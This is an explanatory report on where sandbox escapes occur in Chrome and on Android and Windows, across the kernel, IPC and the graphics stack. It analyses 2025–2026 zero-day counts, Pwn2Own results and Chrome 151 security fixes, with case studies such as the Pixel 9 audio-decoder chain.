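# Where Sandbox Escapes Happen: Kernel, Inter-Process Messaging and Graphics

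## What a sandbox escape is and which ways out exist

A sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on what one process can reach. A process is a running program with its own area of memory, and its privilege is the range of things the operating system lets it do, such as opening a file, using the network or starting another program. Browsers and phones rely on sandboxes because they constantly run code written by strangers, including the programs in most web pages and the apps people install. If an attacker takes over that code, the sandbox should confine the damage to one process. A sandbox escape happens when code running inside a sandbox gains access that the sandbox is meant to deny.

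The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these restrictions. Programs get memory, files and access to hardware from it by making requests called system calls. Kernel drivers are the parts of the kernel that operate devices, such as a graphics chip, and they accept commands from programs. Processes also send requests to one another through inter-process communication (IPC). Chrome has an IPC system called Mojo, and Android apps reach system services through one called Binder.

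### One web page, from script to screen

Chrome is a convenient example because Chromium, the open-source project behind it, publishes its design documents. Suppose someone on a Windows PC opens a page that draws a rotating 3D model.

The browser process is privileged and acts on behalf of the renderers, the sandboxed processes that handle web pages. According to Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020), the browser process starts with the same access rights as the user who launched it, including access to all of that user's files. It assigns a web page to a renderer, while a separate network process fetches the page's data. The renderer then parses the page and runs its JavaScript. Much of the code for this is written in C and C++ for speed, and a mistake in it can let a hostile page run any code its author chooses inside the renderer.

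Chromium's developers plan for that to happen. Following the principles in Chromium's *Sandbox*, they treat a sandboxed process as malicious from roughly the moment it accepts its first outside input. They therefore give a renderer on Windows almost no rights of its own. Windows records those rights in the renderer's token and checks it before letting the renderer open a file or other protected object. Further restrictions keep the renderer from using the clipboard, starting other processes or sending messages to the windows of other programs. The browser process opens most of what the renderer needs and passes it to the renderer. If the page uses a system font, for instance, sandbox code in the renderer forwards the request to the browser process, which opens the font file only if one of its rules allows it.

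Drawing the model involves yet another process. The sandbox keeps the renderer away from the graphics card, as Weber (2010), in *How accelerated rendering works in Chrome/Mac*, explained when Chrome was about to gain 3D features, so Chrome's developers added a GPU process to talk to the graphics driver. Today a page can request 3D graphics through WebGL or through a newer interface, WebGPU. The WebGPU path, which tiszka, bookholt and mattdr, in *WebGPU Technical Report*, describe from an attacker's point of view, runs like this:

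1. The page's script makes a WebGPU call. In the renderer, a Chrome library named Dawn packs the call into a string of bytes.
2. The renderer puts those bytes into memory that it shares with the GPU process. This channel is the command buffer, which also carries WebGL work.
3. The GPU process copies the bytes and unpacks them, and Dawn checks the request. It has to, because the graphics interfaces underneath (Vulkan, Metal and Direct3D) offer little protection against hostile input.
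4. Dawn calls the user-mode graphics driver, a library from the graphics vendor that runs inside the GPU process and prepares work for the kernel driver.
5. The kernel driver hands the work to the graphics chip.

For WebGL, a library called ANGLE checks the commands and translates them for each platform's graphics system. With either interface, data that the page's author controls reaches the lower layers of the graphics system. The page also supplies small programs, called shaders, which the GPU process compiles for the graphics chip to run.

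### Three ways out

A completely sealed renderer would be useless because it couldn't receive or display a page. A working renderer has to make system calls to run, exchange messages with the browser process to get data, and send graphics work to the GPU process, and each of these is a possible way out of the sandbox.

An attacker can escape the sandbox by attacking the kernel directly. Chromium acknowledges that Windows has no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. Linux and Android can block many system calls, but every process needs some of them. Because the kernel enforces the sandbox, an attacker who corrupts kernel memory in the right way can bypass every restriction at once. Gaynor's *Chrome + Windows Exploit* describes a typical attack, in which one flaw gave attackers control of a renderer and a second, in the Windows kernel, let them escape its sandbox.

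The browser process is another target, because it has the user's access rights and accepts messages from renderers. An attacker can use those messages to corrupt its memory, often through a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. By then that memory may hold data supplied by the attacker, and the program acts on it. Such errors arise easily when the lifetime of an object in one process depends on messages from another. In WebGPU, when a page discards a graphics buffer, the renderer sends a message that drops its claim on the matching object in the GPU process. tiszka and colleagues found that Dawn could keep the address of such a buffer without registering its own claim, and so could use the buffer after its release, which was fixed by registering the claim.

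The other method needs no memory error. The attacker sends a well-formed request that the privileged process should refuse but instead carries out. Chromium's guidance for developers who review IPC code is therefore to assume that the attacker fully controls the less trusted side and can send any message, including ones that the normal code never would. Checks inside the renderer cannot stop such an attacker. Chrome evaluates its file rules there only to save time, and the browser process evaluates them again. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that desktop Chrome also ties each renderer to a single site, and the browser process can refuse a renderer's request for another site's data.

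The graphics stack combines both kinds of exposure, since the GPU process takes messages from renderers and passes commands to a kernel driver. Chromium's *Why Graphics?* gives four reasons for attackers' interest in it:

- Web pages can reach many of its features by default.
- It processes complex data, mostly in C++.
- It needs access to kernel drivers, which limits how far any sandbox can restrict it.
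- It loads other companies' code into its own memory.

Google does not control the vendors' drivers, and tiszka and colleagues warn that fixes for third-party code can take longer to reach users, which gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw.

### How the routes combine

Attackers who start from a web page usually need an exploit chain, a series of flaws in which each gives the access needed to exploit the next. The attack that Gaynor describes used two flaws. A chain through the graphics stack might use three: one to take over the renderer, one to take over the GPU process and one in the graphics driver to reach the kernel.

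The number of links depends on how tightly the system restricts the process in the middle. Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, memory corruption in the GPU process counts as running code inside the sandbox if the platform sandboxes that process. The same corruption counts as a sandbox escape when it is triggered from a compromised renderer on a platform where the GPU process has no sandbox. A bug in shared code can therefore be a complete escape on one device and only part of one on another.

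A chain can also combine zero-days and N-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks on software, defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. An N-day is a flaw already public or fixed but still present on devices that have not been updated. This mix helps defenders somewhat, because an update that fixes any one flaw breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

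### How tightly Chrome restricts each process

Chrome for Windows has a built-in page, chrome://sandbox, that lists its running processes and their restrictions. Chromium's developers published an example from Chrome 80 in February 2020. Its sandbox levels range from none, through Limited and Restricted, to Lockdown. The example also shows each process's integrity level, a Windows ranking that by default stops a process from writing to anything ranked above it. Most desktop programs run at Medium. Low is below that, and Untrusted is the lowest.

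| Process | February 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Lockdown, Untrusted | Unchanged |
| GPU process | Limited, Low | Still Low |
| Audio service | Restricted Non Admin, Low | Unchanged |
| Network service | Not sandboxed | Still not sandboxed by default; trials in 2025 and 2026 |

The browser process has no sandbox, so it is not in the list. The audio entry matches later Chromium source code, and the current design document gives the same integrity levels as the 2020 example for renderers and the GPU process.

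The network service has come closest to being sandboxed by default on Windows. In late 2025 Chromium's developers turned on its sandbox by default in the source code, but they reversed the change on 8 December, citing a bug report. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that experiments with the sandbox were continuing. In the default Windows configuration, an attacker who takes over the network service can therefore reach the user's files without a further escape. The attacker may not need a renderer flaw either, because the network service handles data straight from the internet.

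### Phone apps and renderers on phones

On a traditional desktop, a user's programs all run under that user's account and can mostly open the same files. Android instead gives each app its own user ID and storage, and the kernel keeps apps apart, as Android's *Application Sandbox* describes. SELinux, a set of system-wide access rules, adds a second barrier, and since Android 8 a filter has limited which system calls apps can make. To break out of a properly configured app sandbox, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel. An attacker may also get out through privileged system services, because apps send them Binder messages and the services can have flaws of their own.

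An app still needs a good deal of access to be useful, but a renderer needs much less, so Chrome on Android puts its renderers in a stricter sandbox than the one around Chrome itself. According to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, the browser process runs under `untrusted_app`, the SELinux category for ordinary apps. Renderers run under `isolated_app`, with a temporary user ID, almost no system services, and no access to the network, devices or most files. Chrome also applies a stricter system-call filter on top of Android's. A malicious app therefore starts with far more to attack than a malicious web page does.

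The two layers also change what an attacker gains from an escape. On a Windows PC, an attacker who gets from the renderer into the browser process can access the user's files. On Android, the same step gives access to whatever Chrome can reach, which is still serious, but the app sandbox protects other apps. Getting past it takes another flaw, usually in the kernel or a system service.

On Android, Chrome's GPU process runs with the browser process's full privileges, while on Windows it would have a partial sandbox. Android sets the SELinux policy, so Chrome can choose only between the browser process's own category and the stricter `isolated_app`, under which the GPU process cannot work. Chromium's developers are trying to build a middle level themselves. In November 2025, Chromium's source code contained an experimental GPU sandbox for Android, off by default, and Chromium has since added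 a first system-call filter for the GPU process. Neither step shows that ordinary users have the protection yet.

Site isolation is also weaker on phones. Chrome on Android reserves separate renderers only for some sites, mainly those where people log in, and it does not isolate sites at all on devices with less than 2 GB of memory. Chrome on iPhones uses Apple's WebKit engine and has no site isolation. An attacker who controls a renderer on a phone may get data from several websites without escaping the sandbox.

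### The Rule of Two

Chromium's developers decide where risky code may run by a guideline that dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*. As Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* puts it, code may combine at most two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input, meaning input from a source that nobody has verified or in a format too complex to parse with confidence.
- Its authors wrote it in an unsafe language, such as C or C++, which does not prevent memory errors.
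- It runs with high privilege.

The security team will generally not approve a feature with all three, because memory errors are common. As of March 2019, only about 5 of Chromium's 130 public Critical-severity bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption.

Developers can satisfy the rule by rewriting the code in a safe language such as Rust, by moving it into a sandbox, or by accepting only data they can cryptographically prove came from a trustworthy source. They often split the work between processes. PNG, a common image format, is complicated, and its C decoder has had memory errors before. Chrome can decode a PNG in a sandboxed process and send only the grid of pixels to a privileged one. Even if an attacker takes over the decoder with a malicious image, they must then get past a much simpler parser in the privileged process. Some risk remains because the code that unpacks Mojo messages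 there is written in C++. Chromium accepts this risk for speed, and because that code is small and suits fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures.

Because the rule focuses on memory, it does little to stop a privileged process from granting a well-formed request that it should refuse. For example, a file path can arrive intact but point to a location the sender has no right to access. Chromium also cannot apply the rule to code it does not own, such as the vendors' drivers in the GPU process. The guideline classes that process as high-privilege, despite its partial sandbox on Windows, and the drivers process work that began on a web page. Dawn and ANGLE can check that work first, but Chromium cannot rewrite the drivers in Rust.

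The network service on Windows breaks the rule outright, and the Chromium project calls it "a large, soft target". Giving each website its own network process would greatly limit the damage from a takeover, but the many extra processes would reduce efficiency. Developers have started to replace C++, beginning with the browser process. Bawa reported that in early 2026 they began rewriting in Rust the component that checks which sites' data a renderer may use.

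## Counting escapes: recorded attacks, competitions and vendor bug lists

Nobody can harden every process at once, so it helps to know which escape routes attackers use. The evidence comes from investigations of real attacks, hacking contests, and the bug lists that vendors publish with their updates. All three sources are skewed, because investigators see only attacks that were detected and contest entrants choose targets for the prize money. A vendor's list covers only the vendor's own code and mostly reflects where people have been looking for bugs.

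### Escapes that investigators caught in 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a yearly count of zero-days. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 that came to light in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Operating systems accounted for 39 of them, which the team gives as 44%, and 15 of those were in mobile systems. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Nearly half of the 90 were in business products such as firewalls and VPN appliances, which have little to do with sandboxes.

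The categories are based on which product has the flaw, regardless of how the attacker used it, so the 44% is not the share of escapes that go through the kernel. An Android bug that lets an attacker out of Chrome's renderer presumably counts as an operating-system flaw, and so does a Windows bug that gives an intruder administrator rights on an office server, where no browser was involved. Finding the routes requires looking at individual cases. Charrier and colleagues describe five flaws that attackers used to get out of a browser sandbox. The table identifies each by its CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw.

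| Flaw | Route out of the renderer | Where the flaw was | Later step in the recorded chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | Messages | Chrome's IPC code on Windows | None described |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Messages | Android Runtime, reached through Binder | None described |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Graphics | Qualcomm's user-mode graphics driver | Qualcomm's kernel graphics driver |
| CVE-2025-6558 | Graphics | User-mode driver for Mali graphics chips | Timer code in the Linux kernel |
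| CVE-2025-14174 | Graphics | ANGLE and Apple's user-mode graphics driver | None described |

Three of the five chains went through graphics and two through inter-process messages. None went straight from the renderer to the kernel, but two of the graphics chains went on to attack the kernel. That fits Chrome's design on Android, where an attacker who takes over the GPU process is still inside the app sandbox.

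Charrier and colleagues found that all five browser escapes identified in 2025 depended on a particular operating system or graphics chip, so an attacker who wants to reach every Chrome user now needs several of them. They contrast these with three older flaws, from 2021 and 2023, that were generic to the browser's own sandbox. Chrome's developers could still fix or block at least three of the five themselves. CVE-2025-2783 was in the code that carries Chrome's messages, CVE-2025-14174 arose because ANGLE passed on the wrong buffer size, and Google dealt with CVE-2025-6558 by making ANGLE reject the sequence of commands that triggered it.

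### What the record misses

Charrier and colleagues take the fall in browser zero-days as a sign that hardening works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count without making anyone safer. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that operating systems still had more zero-days than browsers. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days found, which is at most eight. If attackers had hidden one more for each of those, browsers would have 16 out of 98, or about 16%, and operating systems would still have 40%. For browsers to draw level, attackers would have to have hidden almost four browser flaws for each one found, and no operating-system flaws.

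The ranking of escape routes could change much more easily, because it is based on only five cases. Three undetected escapes straight into the kernel would put that route level with graphics.

Incomplete chains also distort the count, because when investigators recover only part of an attack, the flaws in the missing part don't appear in any total. The number of mobile zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues attribute some of the rebound to researchers recovering more complete chains. Several of those chains also contained three or more flaws. Fifteen flaws could come from five attacks, so the rise from 9 to 15 is weak evidence that attacks on phones became more common. Missing parts affect the count of escapes most, because an escape by definition comes after the step that first runs the attacker's code.

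The count goes by the year a flaw became public, and attackers may have been using it for much longer. The Qualcomm flaw in the table has a 2025 number, but attackers combined it with a renderer flaw numbered in 2024 and a kernel flaw numbered in 2023. Either they were still attacking phones that had not been updated for a long time, or the chain was already old when somebody found it. In both cases, we can't infer much from it about what attackers preferred in 2025.

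A zero-day count also leaves out N-days, flaws that were already public when attackers used them, and this probably makes the Binder route look rarer than it is. Charrier and colleagues had already seen attackers use related N-days to escape Chrome's sandbox on Android by the same path as CVE-2025-48543. Those escapes matter as much as zero-day escapes to a defender whose users update late.

For the first time, Google's team attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments and others, than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors are particularly interested in phones and browsers, so the recorded escapes may reflect spyware aimed at chosen people more than attacks by ordinary criminals. The team linked nine zero-days to financially motivated groups, whose exploits often targeted business software.

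### Chrome's zero-days in 2026

*Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had patched eight exploited Chrome zero-days in 2026 by 10 November. Some may be flaws that take over a renderer at the start of an exploit chain, so the number of sandbox escapes may be lower than eight.

The April zero-day, CVE-2026-5281, counts as a graphics escape, like three of the five escapes from 2025. It was a use-after-free in Dawn, Chrome's WebGPU library. Positive Technologies' *Google · Google Chrome · CVE-2026-5281* describes it as giving code execution to an attacker who has already compromised the renderer, and as part of chains that escape the browser sandbox.

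One of the two September zero-days, CVE-2026-87491, was a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It let an attacker run code inside the sandbox, according to Markovic (2026) in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, so it was not an escape. Google gave no further details of the attacks. Anyone who used this flaw to reach a victim's files would also have needed an escape, so the public record may well include only the first half of an exploit chain.

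November's CVE-2026-125350, a use-after-free in Chrome's XML code, was probably not an escape either. Chrome parses web pages in sandboxed renderers, and other XML bugs that Google fixed in 2026 let attackers run code only inside the sandbox. This is an inference from similar bugs, and the description of this one would be needed to confirm it.

| Month | Zero-day | Component | Escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
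| February | CVE-2026-2441 | Not in Markovic's list | Unclassified |
| March | CVE-2026-3909 | Not in Markovic's list | Unclassified |
| March | CVE-2026-3910 | Not in Markovic's list | Unclassified |
| April | CVE-2026-5281 | Dawn | Yes |
| June | CVE-2026-11645 | Not in Markovic's list | Unclassified |
| September | CVE-2026-85046 | Not in Markovic's list | Unclassified |
| September | CVE-2026-87491 | V8 | No |
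| November | CVE-2026-125350 | XML | Probably not |

Markovic identifies the five unclassified flaws only by number and month, which isn't enough to classify them. We can therefore say only that at least one of the eight flaws was an escape and at least one was not.

### What contest entrants go after

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which researchers demonstrate previously unknown flaws on stage for cash. Its results are good evidence because the attacks have to work. Entrants attack the latest version of each product, and vendors then have 90 days to fix the flaws before they become public (Paganini, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One*). The table shows the browser entries from Berlin in May 2026 and, for comparison, the attempts to gain higher privileges on Windows and Linux (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). There were no phone entries.

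| Target | Entries | Result | Flaws in the winning entries | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, sandbox escape | 1 | Won | Four logic bugs | $175,000 |
| Firefox, renderer only | 3 | One failed, two withdrawn | None | None |
| Safari, renderer only | 2 | One failed, one withdrawn | None | None |
| Windows 11, privilege escalation | 5 | All won | One access-control error; the rest memory or integer errors | $30,000 down to $7,500 |
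| Red Hat Linux, privilege escalation | 6 | Four won, one failed, one withdrawn | A race condition and memory errors in the entries with details | $20,000 down to $5,000 |

In the only successful browser entry, Orange Tsai, a researcher at the security company DEVCORE, fully escaped the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, which is built on Chromium. The attack combined four logic bugs, which are flaws in what a program allows rather than in how it handles memory. Childs does not name the components involved, so it is unclear whether the escape belongs under messages, graphics or the kernel. It does show that rewriting code in a memory-safe language would not have been enough to stop a skilled attacker, even though most of the known escapes in the recorded attacks of 2025 involved memory errors.

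The other five browser entries could not have shown an escape because they were in "renderer only" categories, in which the entrant takes over the sandboxed process without having to break out of it. All five failed or were withdrawn. Firefox and Safari may have become very hard to break into, but these results are weak evidence of that, since Childs gives no reasons for the withdrawals and there were only two failures, both on stage within a time limit.

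The number of entries against a target depends on the prizes as well as on how weak the target is. The first successful attack on Windows 11 earned $30,000, the second and third $15,000 each, and the fourth and fifth $7,500 each. A researcher with a second Windows flaw therefore has a reason to keep it or work on another product. All five Windows wins together paid $75,000, less than half of what the Edge escape paid. The day after that escape, Orange Tsai won $200,000 for taking over Microsoft's Exchange mail server.

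The Windows and Linux wins are also not browser escapes, because entrants in those categories start with code already running outside any browser sandbox, where they can reach far more of the operating system than a renderer can. Some of the flaws might be reachable from a renderer, but not necessarily all of them. Still, five wins in five attempts suggest that an attacker who gets out of the browser process on Windows will find a way to gain further access.

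Yearly totals are even less informative about escapes. Childs reports 47 unique zero-days and $1,298,250 in prizes for 2026, while Paganini reports 29 flaws and $1,078,750 for the previous Berlin contest. But the 2026 entrants spent much of their time on coding agents, AI databases and server software, and only four of the 47 flaws were in the browser escape.

### Reading a vendor's bug list: Chrome 151

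Vendors' lists, by contrast, contain so many bugs that it is hard to tell which ones matter. Google's notes for Chrome 151, from late July 2026, list 370 security fixes, including seven for critical bugs and 71 for high-severity ones. None of the 370 is for any of the eight zero-days above.

For each bug, the notes give little more than a severity, a type of error and a component. Google restricts access to the details until most users have updated. The obvious first step is to count components, and graphics comes out strongly. Four of the seven critical bugs were in graphics code:

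- Dawn
- ANGLE
- Skia, Chrome's 2D drawing library
- Compositing, which assembles the layers of a page into one picture

Of the 71 high-severity bugs, 25 were in graphics: 20 in ANGLE, two each in WebGL and Skia, and one under the general label "GPU". Two other bugs could arguably count as graphics bugs: a critical one in Ozone, which connects Chrome to the windowing system on Linux and some other platforms, and a high-severity one in a component called Color.

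You can't tell from a component's name which process the faulty code was running in. Dawn, for example, runs partly in the renderer and partly in the GPU process. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18017* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, covers a Dawn bug from Chrome 151 that lets an attacker run code only inside a sandbox. A bug in Skia, CVE-2026-17702, leaks data between websites, which is serious but isn't an escape. The clearest example is outside graphics, in a component called Input, where Chrome 151 fixed two high-severity use-after-frees. One could lead to a sandbox escape and the other only to code execution inside the sandbox, but you can't tell which is which from the release notes.

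What does distinguish them is the one-sentence description that goes with each CVE number. Linux distributors reproduce these descriptions when they update their own packages, as in ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026) and a Chrome 151 tracking entry from Red Hat. Most follow a fixed pattern, which can be read in this order:

1. Look for the outcome. "Perform a sandbox escape" marks a possible escape. "Execute arbitrary code inside a sandbox" and "leak cross-origin data" do not.
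2. Look for the starting point. If the attacker "had compromised the renderer process", the bug is a later link in a chain and is no use without an earlier one.
3. Look for a platform. Some bugs affect only Android, Windows or Mac, and the same component may have a tighter sandbox elsewhere.

The descriptions from ALT Linux and Red Hat, with one more from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17699* (2026), cover all seven critical bugs and 66 of the 71 high-severity ones. Sorting them by outcome changes the count:

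| Severity | Graphics share, by component name | Graphics share of possible escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| High | 25 of 71 | 17 of 36 |
| Both | 29 of 78 (37%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |

The excluded critical bug was in Chrome's updater and could give an attacker already on a Mac higher privileges. Among the high-severity bugs, counting by component name overstates the number of graphics escapes, since at least five of the 25 graphics bugs only expose data, but it overstates the other components by even more. After removing the bugs that can't lead to an escape, graphics accounts for half of the remainder. Graphics now makes up 47% of the high-severity escapes, and the five high-severity bugs without a description could only move that share to between 45% and 51%. Counting Ozone and Color as graphics would raise the combined share to 55%.

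The phrase about the renderer is useful for something else. It separates the escapes that need an earlier flaw from those that may not:

| Possible escapes, critical and high | Attacker must already control the renderer | No such condition |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 11 | 10 |
| Everything else | 18 | 3 |

Almost half of the graphics bugs have no such condition, compared with three of the 21 others. This makes sense because any page's script can send commands to the GPU process through WebGL or WebGPU, so an attacker with the right bug there can skip a step in the exploit chain. That is a better reason to prioritize graphics bugs than how many there are.

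The phrase alone can't identify escapes, because it also appears on nine high-severity bugs that are not escapes, most of which leak data between sites. A bug without the phrase may still require more than a web page to exploit. For example, the bug INCIBE describes in Views, the toolkit for Chrome's own windows and buttons, requires a local attacker with a malicious file.

The labels are also imprecise. Every description of a possible escape includes the word "potentially", so these are judgements about what an attacker might manage, and nobody has necessarily built a working attack. ALT Linux also lists each bug's score under CVSS, a standard severity scale, and part of that score shows whether the damage crosses a security boundary. For two ANGLE bugs, CVE-2026-17677 and CVE-2026-17678, the description mentions a possible sandbox escape but the score shows no boundary crossed, so one of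 the two must be wrong in each case. Another ANGLE bug without the renderer condition, CVE-2026-17691, affects Windows, where the GPU process has a partial sandbox, so "escape" may not mean full access to the user's files.

Descriptions for later releases are somewhat clearer. Those for Chrome 157 on Debian's *chromium* page distinguish between running code "inside the sandbox" and "outside the sandbox". They confirm that a component's name is an unreliable guide to whether a bug is an escape. A use-after-free in GPU, CVE-2026-121052, lets an attacker run code only inside the sandbox, and so does one in Compositing, the component that had a critical escape in Chrome 151. Some bugs let an attacker read memory outside the sandbox without running code there. These give access that the sandbox should deny, but an attacker who wants control still needs another flaw, so whether they count as escapes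 depends on the definition. They are best kept in a separate column.

### Who was looking, and where

Even a perfect count of the bugs listed for Chrome 151 would include only those that people found. Google reported all seven critical bugs and 67 of the 71 high-severity ones itself. It found all 20 of the high-severity ANGLE bugs between 14 May and 13 June 2026. Such a cluster usually means that someone ran a powerful search on one component, increasingly with the help of AI. ANGLE may be buggier than the rest of Chrome, but the same search might have found a similar number of bugs in another component. Defenders would most like to know how many bugs remain after the search, which the list doesn't show.

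Counting only critical and high-severity bugs would also have left out the V8 flaw that attackers were using in September, which Chromium rated medium. Chrome 151 has other bugs that Chromium rated medium but that could lead to escapes. One is a buffer overflow in Dawn, CVE-2026-17758, whose description doesn't require the attacker to have compromised the renderer first. Another, in the Payments component, has a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10.

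A bigger gap is that Chrome's list contains only Chrome's bugs. Neither the 2025 Qualcomm driver flaw nor a hole in the Windows kernel would be on it, so the absence of kernel escapes from the list is not evidence that they are rare. To cover a whole chain, a defender has to combine the browser's list with those of the operating system and the graphics vendor, and check which flaws a renderer or GPU process can reach.

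### When attackers don't need an escape

All of these counts are based on the assumption that an attacker needs to escape the sandbox. A case on Samsung phones shows why that assumption can be wrong. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Following a lead from Meta, Charrier and colleagues found that the files targeted Quram, an image-parsing library specific to Samsung devices. The flaw, CVE-2025-21042, was a memory error that let a malicious image write outside the space set aside for it.

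The images had apparently arrived over WhatsApp, but WhatsApp was not the target. WhatsApp adds the pictures it downloads to Android's shared media store, which is regularly scanned by a Samsung service that provides AI features to other apps. The service used Quram to parse the files it found there, and ran the parser in its own process with no further sandbox. An attacker who took over the parser therefore needed no second flaw to gain all of the service's access, which included every photo and video in the phone's media store.

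The victim probably had to tap the image first. WhatsApp is designed not to download pictures from untrusted contacts automatically, and the team found no evidence that the attackers could bypass this. The team has not confirmed that anyone exploited CVE-2025-21042 before a patch existed, so it is not among the 90 zero-days counted. They describe it because two flaws in the count, CVE-2025-21043 and CVE-2025-43300, share the same conditions for exploitation.

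A count of sandbox escapes leaves this attack out, although it is about as bad for the victim as many that are included. The targeted software also broke Chromium's Rule of Two, since its C++ code parsed files from strangers in a process with valuable access. The bug was relatively easy to find for one of its kind, and researchers reported several others in the same component within months. Samsung's library also lacked some of the compiler protections that make a memory error harder to exploit. Adding those would have helped, but moving the parser into a process that can't open the photo library would have helped more, because an attacker would then have needed a sandbox escape to reach the photos.

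## Escapes through the kernel and its device drivers

An attacker who wants everything on a device usually has to reach the kernel. The attackers on Samsung phones did not need the kernel because they wanted photographs, which the service they took over could already read.

### Why one kernel flaw is enough

The kernel stores a sandbox's restrictions as records in its own memory, such as a renderer's token on Windows or an app's user ID on Android. An attacker who can write to that memory can edit the records so that the kernel's checks allow everything.

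Seth Jenkins of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, demonstrated a sandbox escape through the kernel on a Pixel 9 phone. Once he could write to kernel memory, he switched off SELinux enforcement for the whole phone and gave one of his processes the identity of root, the administrator account. His program then took a picture with the phone's camera and sent it over the internet.

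Jenkins did this through a flaw in a video driver. Linux drivers generally share the memory and rights of the rest of the kernel, so a mistake in a minor driver can be as damaging as one in the code that manages memory. A defender therefore needs to know all the kernel code a sandboxed process can reach, including obscure code.

### How to list what a sandbox can reach

A list of the kernel features a sandboxed process can reach starts with system calls. On Linux and Android, the sandbox's filter shows which ones the process may make. The list also has to include the flags and other values passed with each call, because a single call can do many different things depending on them. Anything the filter allows but the program never uses is a candidate for blocking.

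The next layer is device files. Linux presents most drivers to programs as files in the directories `/dev` and `/proc`. A program opens the file and then reads from it, writes to it, sends the driver numbered commands, or asks for part of the device's memory to appear in its own. Jenkins (2024) set out to find every driver that an ordinary app could open on three Android phones. Trying to open each file in the two directories sounds sufficient, but Android lets apps open some files in directories whose contents they can't list. Jenkins combined several methods to fill the gaps:

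- List the directory from Android's debugging shell, which can see more, and then try to open each file from an app.
- Search the manufacturer's published kernel source for the places where drivers create their files.
- Read the SELinux policy, which generally shows what the developers meant an app to reach.
- Look for privileged processes that open a device for an app and hand back the open file. On the Pixel 7, certain approved apps could apparently get access to Google's machine-learning chip this way.

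On the Pixel 7, Jenkins found little besides the graphics driver that a completely unprivileged app could open. The other two phones, a Xiaomi and an Asus with MediaTek chips, also exposed drivers for decoding JPEG images and managing performance. An app could open the JPEG driver but the debugging shell couldn't, so a test run only from the shell would have missed it. *The Doom of Device Drivers*, a study of 131 Android devices, largely automated the search for reachable drivers by recovering the access rules from the devices' firmware. It found 11 drivers beyond the graphics ones that untrusted apps could reach.

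An open driver may accept dozens of commands, and each can have its own flaws. RET2 (2022) describes a further level of structure in Apple's drivers. A program contacts a driver's service, opens one of several numbered interfaces, called user clients, and then calls numbered functions through it. A complete list for a Mac or iPhone therefore includes every function behind every user client the sandbox permits. Programs can also share memory with a driver, so the list should include the data they put there.

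### Windows in 2019: a menu function reachable from a web page

In *Disclosing vulnerabilities to protect users across platforms*, Lecigne (2019) disclosed the two zero-days used in the attack that Gaynor describes. CVE-2019-5786 was a flaw in Chrome. The escape used CVE-2019-0808, a flaw in Win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and drawing.

The kernel flaw was a null pointer dereference. Win32k's code for dragging over a menu sometimes used address zero as if a menu item were stored there. In an ordinary program, such a mistake usually just causes a crash. On Windows 7, however, a process could put its own data at address zero, so the kernel could use data the attacker had prepared.

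Google had seen the attack only on 32-bit Windows 7, and Lecigne strongly believed that newer versions were safe from it. Gaynor worked out the probable reasons from the few details then public:

- Windows 8 introduced Win32k lockdown, a setting that blocks a process from making any Win32k system call. Chrome used it for its renderers, so on Windows 10 a renderer could not have reached the faulty function.
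- Windows 8 also stopped processes from putting data at address zero.
- Windows 10 began using two processor features that keep the kernel from running code in a program's memory or reading data there by accident.

None of these defenses depends on anyone knowing about the bug. The first is the most thorough because it also covers every other flaw in Win32k, including undiscovered ones. The setting could be that broad because a renderer doesn't need Win32k. Removing access to risky kernel code has been harder on phones because apps and media decoders use some of it for hardware acceleration.

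### Pixel 9: from an audio message to the kernel

Google Messages automatically transcribes incoming audio. Google Project Zero pointed out that this lets a stranger send data to a phone's audio decoders without the owner opening the message. One of those decoders is the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most Android manufacturers include. Dolby ships it to most of them as compiled code, without the source code.

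A flaw in the decoder, CVE-2025-54957, made it miscalculate the size of a block of memory. An audio file states the length of a certain piece of its data, and the format sets no upper limit on that length. If the length was enormous, the calculation overflowed and produced a very small number. The decoder then set aside a block of that size and copied too much data into it, which let an attacker take over the decoding process.

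That process runs in a sandbox, under an SELinux category called `mediacodec` that Android intends for software decoders. Jenkins had written a tool, DriverCartographer, to find the drivers a given category can reach. It showed that `mediacodec` could open `/dev/bigwave`, the driver for the part of the Pixel's chip that speeds up AV1 video decoding. An audio decoder doesn't need video hardware, but this one apparently had access because it shared a category with decoders that do.

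Jenkins found three bugs in the BigWave driver in a couple of hours. Someone had already reported the first in February 2024, and it was still there in June 2025, although the fix was to swap two lines of code.

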